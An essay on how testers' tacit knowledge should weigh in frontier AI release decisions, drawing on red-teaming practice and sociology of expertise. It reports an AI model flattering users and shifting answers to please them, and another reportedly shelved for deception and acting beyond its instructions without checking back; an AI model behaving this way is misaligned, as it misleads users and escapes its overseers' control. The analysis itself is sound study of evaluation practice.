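# Practitioner Knowledge and Formal Authority in Decisions to Release Frontier AI Models

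## Who tests a frontier model and who approves its release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test each model before deciding whether to release it. They may be releasing a new model or a modest update to an existing one, either to the public or only to their own staff. Executives, committees and boards usually make the decision, and they work from documents and test scores. The testers have spent many hours with the model itself, and some of what they learned may never be written down.

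Suppose an update does well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but a few experienced testers say the model seems wrong somehow and have no score or repeatable failure to support this. The company must decide whether to launch. OpenAI faced almost exactly this choice in April 2025 over an update to its GPT-4o model. It launched, and within about a week had withdrawn the update and called the launch a mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

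A decision to hold back a model is easier to defend when its test scores are bad. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model named GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It had also done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Jain could cite this comparison with an earlier model, while the uneasy testers of April 2025 had no similar evidence to offer.

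### The people who handle the model

Practitioners are the people who test, monitor or run a model directly. They fall into several overlapping groups, each working with the model under different conditions.

Internal expert testers are employees who use a new model in an open-ended way before launch. At OpenAI, they are experienced model designers who have absorbed the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. They spend long stretches talking with each new model, and OpenAI acknowledges that the work involves "an element of judgment and taste". They are best at judging whether the model's answers come across as helpful and respectful in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking it and no test has set the questions in advance.

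Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. The name comes from American war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and the AI field adopted it from computer security. These testers know how the model behaves at its worst and which odd phrasings and long, indirect conversations get past its safeguards.

Red-teamers include salaried employees, outside specialists, contracted vendors, crowdworkers and volunteers, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Early in its work, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". More than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting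 Framework 2.0* reports that the company worked on GPT-4o in 2024 with over 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages.

We can learn little from numbers like these about how much any one tester gets to see. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red-teaming in China, including in-house testers, contractors, and engineers who did it alongside their own jobs. More than half had under a year's experience. One interviewee oversaw a system that writes comments under posts on a large social media platform. Each of the four members of his team watched a separate list of keywords, and they discussed only the keywords. Someone in that job may learn little about the model beyond their own list. The interviews show that a "red-teamer" can be an experienced specialist or a novice working from a list of keywords.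 But the sample is small, comes from one country and includes five university researchers, so it cannot show how common such arrangements are at the American companies.

Some outside experts test a model without attacking it. OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. The specialists then scored how much the models' guidance would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from red-teaming, which tries to break particular safeguards. Judging whether plausible instructions would work in a laboratory usually takes laboratory training, which even a gifted red-teamer may lack.

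Trust-and-safety staff write the rules for using a model, review harmful use and act on it. Anthropic's Safeguards team does this for Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's systems summarize individual interactions and then examine the summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda campaign whose messages look harmless one at a time. Anthropic also has investigators who read what real attackers typed, whereas red-teamers have to imagine an attacker. The investigators reconstruct what a malicious user did and how, and ban the accounts involved, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page.

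Finally, operators run a model in a live service, where they see it in long sessions, on messy real work, and combined with the software around it. Anthropic is an operator as well as a developer, since it runs Claude Code, a programming tool built on its models. In March and April 2026, three separate changes to that tool made it worse for some users. One was a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product all missed it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says users made the fixes possible by sending specific, reproducible examples. But knowledge from live use comes late and mixed with noise, and the company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

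### From training to release

OpenAI published an unusually full description of how an update to ChatGPT reached users in 2025. Other companies follow similar main steps, though the details differ.

Training an update normally starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. Engineers train it further on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them, but the combination can behave in ways that no separate test revealed.

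The company then runs evaluations. An evaluation is a repeatable test that yields a score or a pass or fail, such as a fixed set of mathematics problems or requests for dangerous instructions. It covers only what somebody thought to measure. In 2025 OpenAI let only some evaluations block a launch, chiefly those about direct harm by malicious users. It measured deception and hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) mostly to track progress. That has evidently changed, since deception counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. The range of evaluations has also grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public safety document for an earlier model in that series, covers deceptive dealings with users, obedience to restrictions and conversations about mental health, along with outside tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research and by the UK AI Security Institute.

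Red-teaming is the adversarial search for failures, and it produces findings more than scores. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety because a different attacker might have succeeded. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that its results describe one moment under particular conditions. Timing also matters. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o red-teamers successive versions over several months, whereas Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often takes place after the product is finished and just before its public release. By then, a finding can lead to a patch or a delay but is unlikely to change the design.

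In hands-on testing, internal experts use the model in an open-ended way to catch what the automated tests miss. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check".

If the model still looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, giving two versions to different users and comparing how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure whether users liked an answer but not whether it was good for them, since users who enjoy flattery will rate it as highly as others rate sound advice.

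The model is then approved and rolled out gradually, while staff watch how it behaves and can go back to the old version. Fully restoring the earlier GPT-4o took around 24 hours, on top of the days it took for the problem to become clear.

Companies now often give a model to their own staff well before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, earlier that year, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Giving employees access to a model is therefore already a release decision that carries risks,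 and what people notice in use may soon become a formal test.

### Knowing, advising and deciding

Knowing that something is wrong with a model, being asked about it, and being able to stop its release are three different things for a tester, and public discussion tends to confuse them. When a company announces that 100 outside experts tested its model, it is reporting that it consulted them. The number doesn't show whether any of them objected, or what would have happened if they had.

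Formal authority is the right, under a company's rules or the law, to approve, delay or stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. So even a group of senior people who work solely on safety has an advisory role. An expert tester with a bad feeling about a model is at least one step further from the decision, and has to persuade someone who must then persuade someone else.

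Outside testers can know a lot about a model and still have very little say in whether it is released. Those who assess OpenAI's models before release sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI writes that their input helps "to inform" its deployment decisions, and that no payment depends on the result. Outside reviewers had no veto over the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, but they did influence how OpenAI assessed it. Before the release, the company spent several weeks taking their recommendations on how it had estimated the worst-case risks. It changed its method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave written reasons for rejecting the rest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which four organisations (Apollo Research,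 METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company, with protocols for talking to employees and settling disputes. Assessors who work on site can learn much more, but access alone does not give them the right to stop a launch.

Authority also affects what practitioners can learn. A contracted red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that leaders had become furious and ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders, the "blue team", to win. Employees have more security than contractors, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task, or to voice concerns in public without breaching a confidentiality agreement. Trust-and-safety staff can shut down an abusive account, but that is a much smaller power than withdrawing the model.

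### Two worries

Decision-makers may discard true warnings, even in good faith, because nobody has quantified them. In a launch meeting, an A/B result has a size and a direction, and everyone present can estimate the cost of a delay. Someone who says "it feels off" can give neither a size nor a direction, and cannot say what would settle the matter. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research on ethics work inside companies that found the same problem. Staff struggled to quantify ethical concerns in firms that relied on metrics and to prioritize those concerns under launch pressure, and they took a personal risk by raising them.

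On the other hand, a judgement given without reasons may be wrong or biased, and nobody can hold its author to account. Gillespie and colleagues recall that early social media moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down", and that gut feelings stood in, "sometimes poorly", for the public's sense of harm. Platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms that women and marginalised groups faced. Red-teaming has the same weakness, because the choice of testers and scenarios reflects a company's guesses about what might go wrong. CSET warns of blind spots and of testers who resemble neither ordinary users nor skilled attackers. A handful of model designers with the same training and taste could easily mistake an unfamiliar style for a fault, or see nothing wrong with a model that treats other people badly.

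If a company accepts only quantitative evidence, it keeps testers' prejudices and passing moods out of the decision, but it also excludes early signs of problems it cannot yet measure. If it lets an experienced tester stop a launch without giving reasons, it may catch those problems, but it also gives a veto to someone whose errors no one can check. How much weight an unexplained warning deserves depends a good deal on how often such warnings turn out to be right. The public record is lopsided because companies write long accounts of launches that went wrong but have little reason to publish cases in which a tester felt uneasy, the model was released anyway, and it was fine.

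## What tacit knowledge is and how much of it can be written down

Philosophers and sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that a person uses in practice but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. A tester who says that a model "feels off" but can't explain why may not have had time to work out her reasons, or she may be using an ability that nobody knows how to describe. The difference matters to a company with a launch date because another week would help in the first case but might not in the second.

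The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million, but usually can't say how. We must be taking in the eyes and the mouth, but our attention is on the person. Polanyi describes this in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* as attending *from* particulars, which he calls "proximal", *to* the "distal" whole that they make up. We can also look at the same particulars in isolation, but then we know them in a different way.

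On Polanyi's account, a tester who has talked to a model for several days uses details such as its choice of words, the length of its answers and how quickly it agrees with her to perceive its overall character, without focusing on the details themselves. We should therefore expect her to struggle to say which details made the difference, even if she has noticed a real fault. But someone who is merely tired of the model should struggle too, and the account gives no way to tell the two apart.

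### Why some knowledge stays untold

Polanyi's "can" is ambiguous. In the dictionary, "tacit" means *unspoken*, but he seems to have meant *unspeakable*. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent much of his career watching physicists work, tries to clear this up in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) by sorting tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from telling it.

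*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell each other but don't, because of the relationship they happen to have. Some of it is secret. Some would cost too much to write down. For example, an old warehouseman could never list the whole stock, but he walks straight to the right shelf when someone shows him a broken part. The company could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but may decide that it isn't worth the money. Often the speaker doesn't realise that the listener lacks an essential fact, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Sometimes a person does the right thing out of habit, and nobody, including them, knows that it matters.

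*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing, in which a rider tipping over at an angle α should steer towards that side in a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. Nobody can ride by working this out, but a robot with quick enough reactions might, so Collins attributes the obstacle to human limits rather than to the task.

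*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in one. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but Collins treats riding in traffic as partly collective, because a cyclist has to understand what other road users expect. Similarly, a rule against walking too close to strangers is no use to someone who can't tell how close is too close, and the answer differs between an empty pavement and a crowded one. Further rules could spell this out, but applying them would require still more rules, without end. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, denies that we need a "collective" to explain any of this and appeals instead to people's social capacities for understanding each other. On either view, a tester learns this kind of knowledge by dealing with people, so the practical implications for her are much the same.

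### What physicists could not learn from papers

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a new high-pressure gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970, and a considerable literature soon followed. Yet nobody Collins interviewed had got one working from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

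Rivalry was part of the reason. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But experts who were willing to share also left things out, because they didn't fully understand their own machines. In the later book, Collins gives the example of a physicist named Bob Harrison, who knew that certain leads had to be "short". He made them what he considered short, and his laser failed. To get them short enough, he had to mount heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench. Physicists only later identified the inductance of the leads as the crucial variable and settled on a maximum length of eight inches.

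Written instructions could also make a task seem to need more precision than it did. The source laboratory for one laser design supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

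Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. This suggests a problem for any company where a tester's unease reaches the decision-makers through a manager's summary.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a slower case. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and then hosted a Russian colleague for a week. He left them a crystal, and they tried twenty different suspensions on it over three weeks without success. He then checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal was not so good after all. They went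 on believing him because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

They learned how patient to be. They used to accept a value that had stayed the same all morning, while their visitor went on making tiny adjustments for days. They also learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread. A diagram in a Russian book had shown one, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. The thread also needed the right amount of grease, because too much made the crystal wobble and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, and had no words for the right quantity. Collins calls this *ostensive* knowledge, meaning one person can show it to another but cannot usefully describe it.

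Both studies are good evidence that competent people can fail with the documents in front of them. They are weaker evidence for trusting a tester, because the physicists' experiments eventually settled the question, for example by showing whether the laser worked. No comparable test is available on launch day to settle whether a model is "off". The Glasgow team also kept trusting the Russians through a run of failures that, as Collins remarks, would almost count as disproof of a paranormal effect. If the Russians had been wrong, that trust would have prolonged the mistake.

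Nuclear weapons designers more closely resemble a release committee, since they have to vouch for a device they cannot test thoroughly. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, have been uninvented. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* quotes American designers, whose computer programs ran to as many as a million lines and still left out "major pieces of physics". A prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield counted as pretty good, and experienced designers judged which outputs to believe. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't because it was "too dynamic".

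The designers had an interest in saying so, as MacKenzie points out, because some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests. AI testers have a similar interest in being irreplaceable. The history is better evidence, but it is mixed. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. But much of that time went into building an atomic industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Yet the first test in every country after the United States seems to have succeeded, mostly without help from anyone who had done it before. So capable outsiders can rebuild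 tacit knowledge, but it takes them years, while a company deciding on a model update has days or weeks.

### What is inside "it feels off"

A hypothetical tester has used every version of a chatbot for two years. After three days with a new update, she says it feels off. A patient colleague spends an afternoon asking her questions.

Some of it comes out quickly. She mentions that the model agreed with her about a contract clause, then agreed again when she changed her mind. The old version used to object. She hadn't told anyone because she assumed everybody knew, which is a plain case of mismatched saliences. The colleague then notices that she always tells the model who wrote the draft she is asking about, something she has done for years without thinking of it as a test. The model praises the draft when she says it is hers and criticises the same draft when she says a stranger wrote it.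 Once the colleague writes the test down, anyone can repeat it. All of this is relational knowledge, and getting it out took time and someone who asked good questions.

The tone is harder to convey. She calls it "gushing", but her colleague reads an answer and finds nothing wrong with any sentence. She then puts ten old answers beside ten new ones to the same prompts, and by the fourth pair he sees the problem. The transcripts serve the same purpose as the greased thread in Glasgow. They are limited evidence because she picked the pairs, and ten examples cannot show how common the fault is. An excerpt may also miss a problem that builds up over forty exchanges, and the colleague would then have to use the model himself to see it.

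Her ability to spot the tone at a glance probably also has a somatic side, because practice has changed how she reads. The company could ask her to label a few thousand answers and then train a classifier to reproduce her labels. Collins counts mechanising a task as one way of making knowledge explicit. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that what a machine can do elsewhere has no bearing on how a person knows something. A release committee should keep this objection in mind, because the classifier would extend her verdicts to many thousands of answers without giving the committee her reasons.

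She thinks a reply to a man whose father has just died is wrong, although it is kind and breaks none of the company's written rules. It reads like a sympathy card, she says, and a friend would have been plainer. She knows this from a lifetime among people who talk in a certain way. In another family or language, the formal phrases might be right and the plain ones cold. A rule such as "be warm but not effusive" has the same problem as the rule about walking too close to strangers, because somebody still has to know what counts as effusive to this man, this week. More time would produce more examples and better rules of thumb, but never a complete instruction.

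Collins thought in 2010 that machines would be unable to handle this sort of context for the foreseeable future, because nobody knew how to socialise them. Language models have since learned a great deal of it, which weakens his claim about machines, but they did so without anyone writing down the rules. A company that asks a second model to grade the reply to the grieving man still cannot fully trace the verdict to reasons, and the grader may well share the first model's taste.

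### Turning the remark into an evaluation

Suppose the company builds an evaluation from the contract clause. Engineers write 500 conversations in which a user states an opinion, gets the model's answer and then reverses the opinion for no good reason. The score is the share of reversals that the model endorses.

The company gains a lot from this. An engineer can run the test overnight on every candidate model and compare the result with the previous version. People at the launch meeting can consider the score alongside the A/B results. Sceptics can read the 500 conversations and argue about them. The test also still works if the tester is ill or leaves, and it can provide evidence against her judgment. If the new version does no worse than the old one, either she was wrong about the model's tendency to agree or the problem is something else.

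But the evaluation covers only the fault that she and her colleague managed to name. A model could hold its ground in all 500 conversations and still call every business plan brilliant, and the test doesn't include the reply to the grieving man. In Polanyi's terms, the engineers have taken one particular out of the whole and measured it in isolation. Her original remark was open-ended, and the danger is that someone at the launch meeting will treat a good score as a full answer to it. The danger is greater if engineers train the model to do well on the test, since they may remove the one symptom it measures and leave the rest.

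How much knowledge is lost in writing it down depends on whether anyone has identified the variable that matters. Laser builders lost very little when the instruction to keep a lead "short" became "eight inches or less", because the lead's inductance was what mattered. Specifications of the exact electrode shapes were just as precise but mattered much less. We have no equivalent of circuit theory for judging whether a new test of a chatbot's manner measures something important, like lead length, or something much less important, like electrode shape.

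As a partial remedy, weapons designers used a new computer program only once it could reproduce the results of earlier nuclear tests, according to MacKenzie. An AI company could similarly run a new evaluation on old versions that its testers liked and disliked, and check whether the scores match the testers' opinions. But one weapons designer warned that several different models could fit the same test data, and that each might be "completely wrong" in circumstances nobody had tried. New evaluations also depend on somebody noticing the next fault in use, as happened with OpenAI's long-task model.

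### The objection that it is only unwritten so far

An engineer could object that tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has articulated yet. The length of the laser leads was eventually specified as a number. The management writers Nonaka and Takeuchi describe how developers worked out the unspoken skill of kneading dough and built it into a bread-making machine. The imagined tester put much of what she knew into words in one afternoon. On this view, a company that treats her unease as too deep to explain is excusing her from the work of explaining it.

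I think this objection is right about much of what testers leave unsaid. Collins concedes that any single piece of relational knowledge can be told, but he replies that people can never tell all of it at once. A speaker would have to know everything that each listener lacks, and we would have to complete science to recognise every habit that matters. He makes a stronger claim about collective knowledge, which he says nobody yet knows how to make explicit.

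Testers could probably explain any particular worry about a model within a month. But each new model behaves in some new ways, so on the day of the release decision they will usually have noticed something they haven't yet explained.

Thornton raises a different problem, which is that tacit knowledge has to be *knowledge* as well as tacit. Some laser builders copied a design with short leads without knowing that the length mattered. Their laser worked, but Thornton doubts that they knew anything about the leads. Likewise, it would be odd to say that our tester *knew* the model was flattering authors before her colleague pointed out the pattern. A committee can fairly ask what she claims to know. Yet the builders' habit was worth keeping whether or not it counts as knowledge, and a company that replaces its experienced testers with a written protocol may lose useful habits that nobody thought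 to list.

### What each view means for release rules

If the engineer is right, a company can reasonably insist on written findings. An expert who felt uneasy would get a short delay and some help, and the company would then decide based on whatever she had written. This rule is sensible for most relational knowledge, provided the company actually gives her the time.

Collins's reply means that the rule has to state what happens to a warning that is still unexplained at the deadline. If the tester has found nothing to write down by then, the company has learned something, but it has not shown that she was wrong. To allow for ostensive knowledge, the rule should also accept transcripts as evidence and have the people who decide spend some time with the model, since a summary from someone who has never used it may leave out what matters.

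If some of the knowledge is collective, a complete written case is impossible, however much time is allowed. Even with better documents, the company must still decide whose judgement counts and for which users, because a tester's understanding of one community may be of little use in another.

Weapons laboratories made this kind of choice. When a component arrived with a nick or a scratch, the production plant sent a report to the designers, who judged whether the defect mattered. MacKenzie reports that in the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Senior managers at the laboratories still hold that the reliability of the whole stockpile ultimately rests on expert judgement, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* But those experts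 had years of training, and colleagues reviewed every design intensively before production. Many of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, were still novices.

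## Whose experience counts as expertise

The weapons laboratories recognised their designers as experts, but many other people learn a great deal from long practice without getting that recognition. Sociologists have argued for more than thirty years about how much say such people should have in technical decisions, and much of the argument goes back to the case of sheep farmers in the north of England.

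### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, heavy rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the British uplands, including the hills of Cumbria. The government assured the public there was no health risk, but on 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. In late July it extended the ban indefinitely, and it did not lift the last restrictions until 1 June 2012. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, puts the number of sheep originally affected at more than four million, about a fifth of the country's total.

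The calculation behind the three weeks was reasonable. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. The first worrying samples were 50 per cent over the official limit, so three weeks on clean grass would have brought those lambs below half the limit. Scientists expected the grass to be clean because, in the lowland soils they had studied, caesium binds to clay and plants cannot take it up. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots kept drawing it into the new grass that the sheep ate.

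The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), used long interviews with Cumbrian farmers to show what else the scientists had missed. Hill sheep graze on unfenced land, and farmers save a little valley grass for fattening lambs before sale. Officials advised farmers to keep the lambs on this cleaner grass until their caesium levels fell. The farmers knew that a whole flock would strip it within days, and that the next year's lambs would suffer too. Some followed the advice to wait anyway, and lost their compensation because they had not sold in time.

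The scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect the sheep. They spread it at different concentrations on separate plots and fenced sheep into each one. Farmers told them that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

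This knowledge was useful, but it was about sheep and grass, so the farmers could not have corrected the mistake about soil chemistry. Some ecologists told Wynne that they themselves could have corrected it and had warned the government, but that official advisers with a background in physical science ignored them. So the case shows officials overlooking both the farmers and a group of formally qualified scientists.

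The farmers had weaker grounds for blaming the contamination on Sellafield, the nuclear complex next door, which had a history of secrecy about a serious fire in 1957. Scientists said the mix of caesium isotopes clearly showed that it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium did, and that the rest came from older sources, including weapons tests and the fire. The farmers were therefore partly right, but they had relied largely on their distrust of people who had misled them before, which gave them good reason to doubt official confidence but little evidence of where the caesium came from.

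Wynne thinks the farmers rejected the scientists' advice mainly because it threatened their identity as skilled specialists. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questions how much this interpretation adds to a story of bad advice and ignored warnings. The simpler story is enough for a company that wants to avoid the same mistakes: officials confidently made a prediction about conditions they had not studied, and did not ask the people who worked in those conditions every day.

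### The activists who learned the science

American AIDS activists had much more success. In the late 1980s, many people with AIDS wanted to join clinical trials because they had no other way to get a promising drug. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded anyone who had taken certain other medicines. Terry Sutton, an activist at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial of one drug because he had already tried another.

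AIDS activists knew that patients were lying to get into trials and that some were secretly taking other medicines once they were in. The trial designers had not allowed for this, and their strict rules were producing messy data. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists turned this knowledge into influence, as does *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996).

The activists began by learning the scientific vocabulary. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the scientific words he didn't know. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other activists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but said Harrington later became an important contributor.

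The activists also joined an existing argument among researchers. In 1983, Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished between "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients to get a clean answer, and "pragmatic" trials, which accept the variety of ordinary medical practice. Activists pressed for pragmatic trials and found allies among statisticians and doctors. They argued that admitting women, drug users and ethnic minorities would be fairer and would show whether a drug worked in the people who would eventually take it. Researchers widened their entry criteria and let more patients take other medicines during a trial. Activists became full voting members of the government committees that oversaw the development of AIDS drugs.

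### Why researchers listened to the activists

Both groups knew things the official experts needed to know. The activists had learned to express their knowledge in the experts' terms, while the farmers had learned their craft by word of mouth and apprenticeship and had nothing in writing. Wynne found that each side considered evidence only if it came in a familiar form. But the farmers objected to the fences in plain English, and a scientist needed no training in sheep farming to ask a follow-up question.

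Power probably mattered at least as much. Researchers could not run a trial unless patients enrolled and followed the rules, and the activists could bring more than a thousand protesters to a government agency's headquarters. The Ministry of Agriculture did not need the farmers' cooperation in the same way. The farmers needed the ministry's permission to sell their sheep, and many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, so they kept some doubts private. The leading activists were also mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, much like the researchers. With only two cases, in different countries, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Still, an AI company should not assume that the testers who get the most attention in meetings know the most.

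As the activists gained a hearing and learned more science, some came to support the stricter trials they had once criticised. Other activists accused them of losing touch, and Epstein describes a split between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. One former activist told him that she had never really represented people with AIDS, only activists. If a company picks one articulate contractor to speak for hundreds of others, that contractor may not represent them either.

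### Contributory and interactional expertise

Harry Collins, who had studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans saw a danger in drawing too broad a lesson from such cases. Earlier sociologists had shown that people without scientific credentials can also have useful knowledge. That finding helped with what Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, call the "problem of legitimacy", the public's unwillingness to accept decisions made by a closed circle of experts. It didn't solve the "problem of extension", which is on what grounds a committee that has admitted the farmers can exclude anyone else.

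Collins and Evans judge whether experience counts as expertise by what a person can do. Someone with *contributory expertise* knows enough to contribute to the work of a field. Someone with *interactional expertise* knows enough to discuss that work intelligently with the people who do it, but could not do it themselves. The distinction comes from Collins and Evans's own field, sociology, where a researcher who spends years among physicists can learn to talk about their experiments without being able to run one.

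On this account, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill grazing and did not need to learn any radiochemistry. The scientists would only have had to learn how to talk to them about sheep. If neither side can talk to the other, Collins and Evans recommend a go-between who understands both. This is in slight tension with Collins's earlier finding that a middleman who had never built a laser could not pass on how to build one. A go-between can probably convey an argument, such as the objection to the fences, much better than a skill.

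Collins and Evans also reject the phrase "lay expertise", because the farmers were specialists in hill sheep, even though they had no certificates. By the same reasoning, a scientist outside her own specialty has no special authority. A chief executive with a doctorate in machine learning who has spent an hour with a new model may know less about its behaviour than a contractor who has spent a month attacking it. Collins and Evans do allow that people who have done similar work before will manage it better, which gives an executive who used to be a tester an advantage over other executives.

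Their theory sometimes calls for less participation. In July 1984, Britain's electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a nuclear waste flask in front of spectators and television cameras, and invited the public to conclude that the flasks were safe. The flask survived, but other specialists noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels from its wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels digging into the ground could have made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. Viewers saw the whole test but lacked the specialist knowledge to judge it.

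Collins and Evans separate expertise from a right to be consulted by imagining that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and had a strong claim to be consulted about losing them, but they would have known nothing about grazing. People can have a political claim to take part in a decision because they stand to lose from it, or a technical claim because they understand the matter. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often have both.

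### Who sets the question

Critics replied in the same journal the following year. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, argued that the public takes part in technical decisions to challenge how officials frame a question and to hold them accountable for how they use expert advice, as well as to supply missing expertise. In her view, a society's institutions help determine what counts as relevant expertise, so a sociologist cannot simply sort people into experts and non-experts beforehand. In another article, *Technologies of Humility*, she recommended that policymakers examine how they have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what they can learn.

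In *Seasick on the Third Wave*, Wynne (2003) attacked what he called "propositionalism", the habit of treating a public issue as a set of factual claims for experts to check. Somebody has already decided which claims matter, and the public may be objecting to that decision. Wynne (2008) complained that Collins and Evans had misread his work, and contrasted a dispute about expertise with one about people's "concerns and meanings".

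In their reply, *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, Collins and Evans (2003) accepted that framing is political but maintained that the technical questions remain. Once people agree on what to ask, they still need to know who is competent to answer. The original paper had already conceded that experts may be working on different questions from the ones that concern the public.

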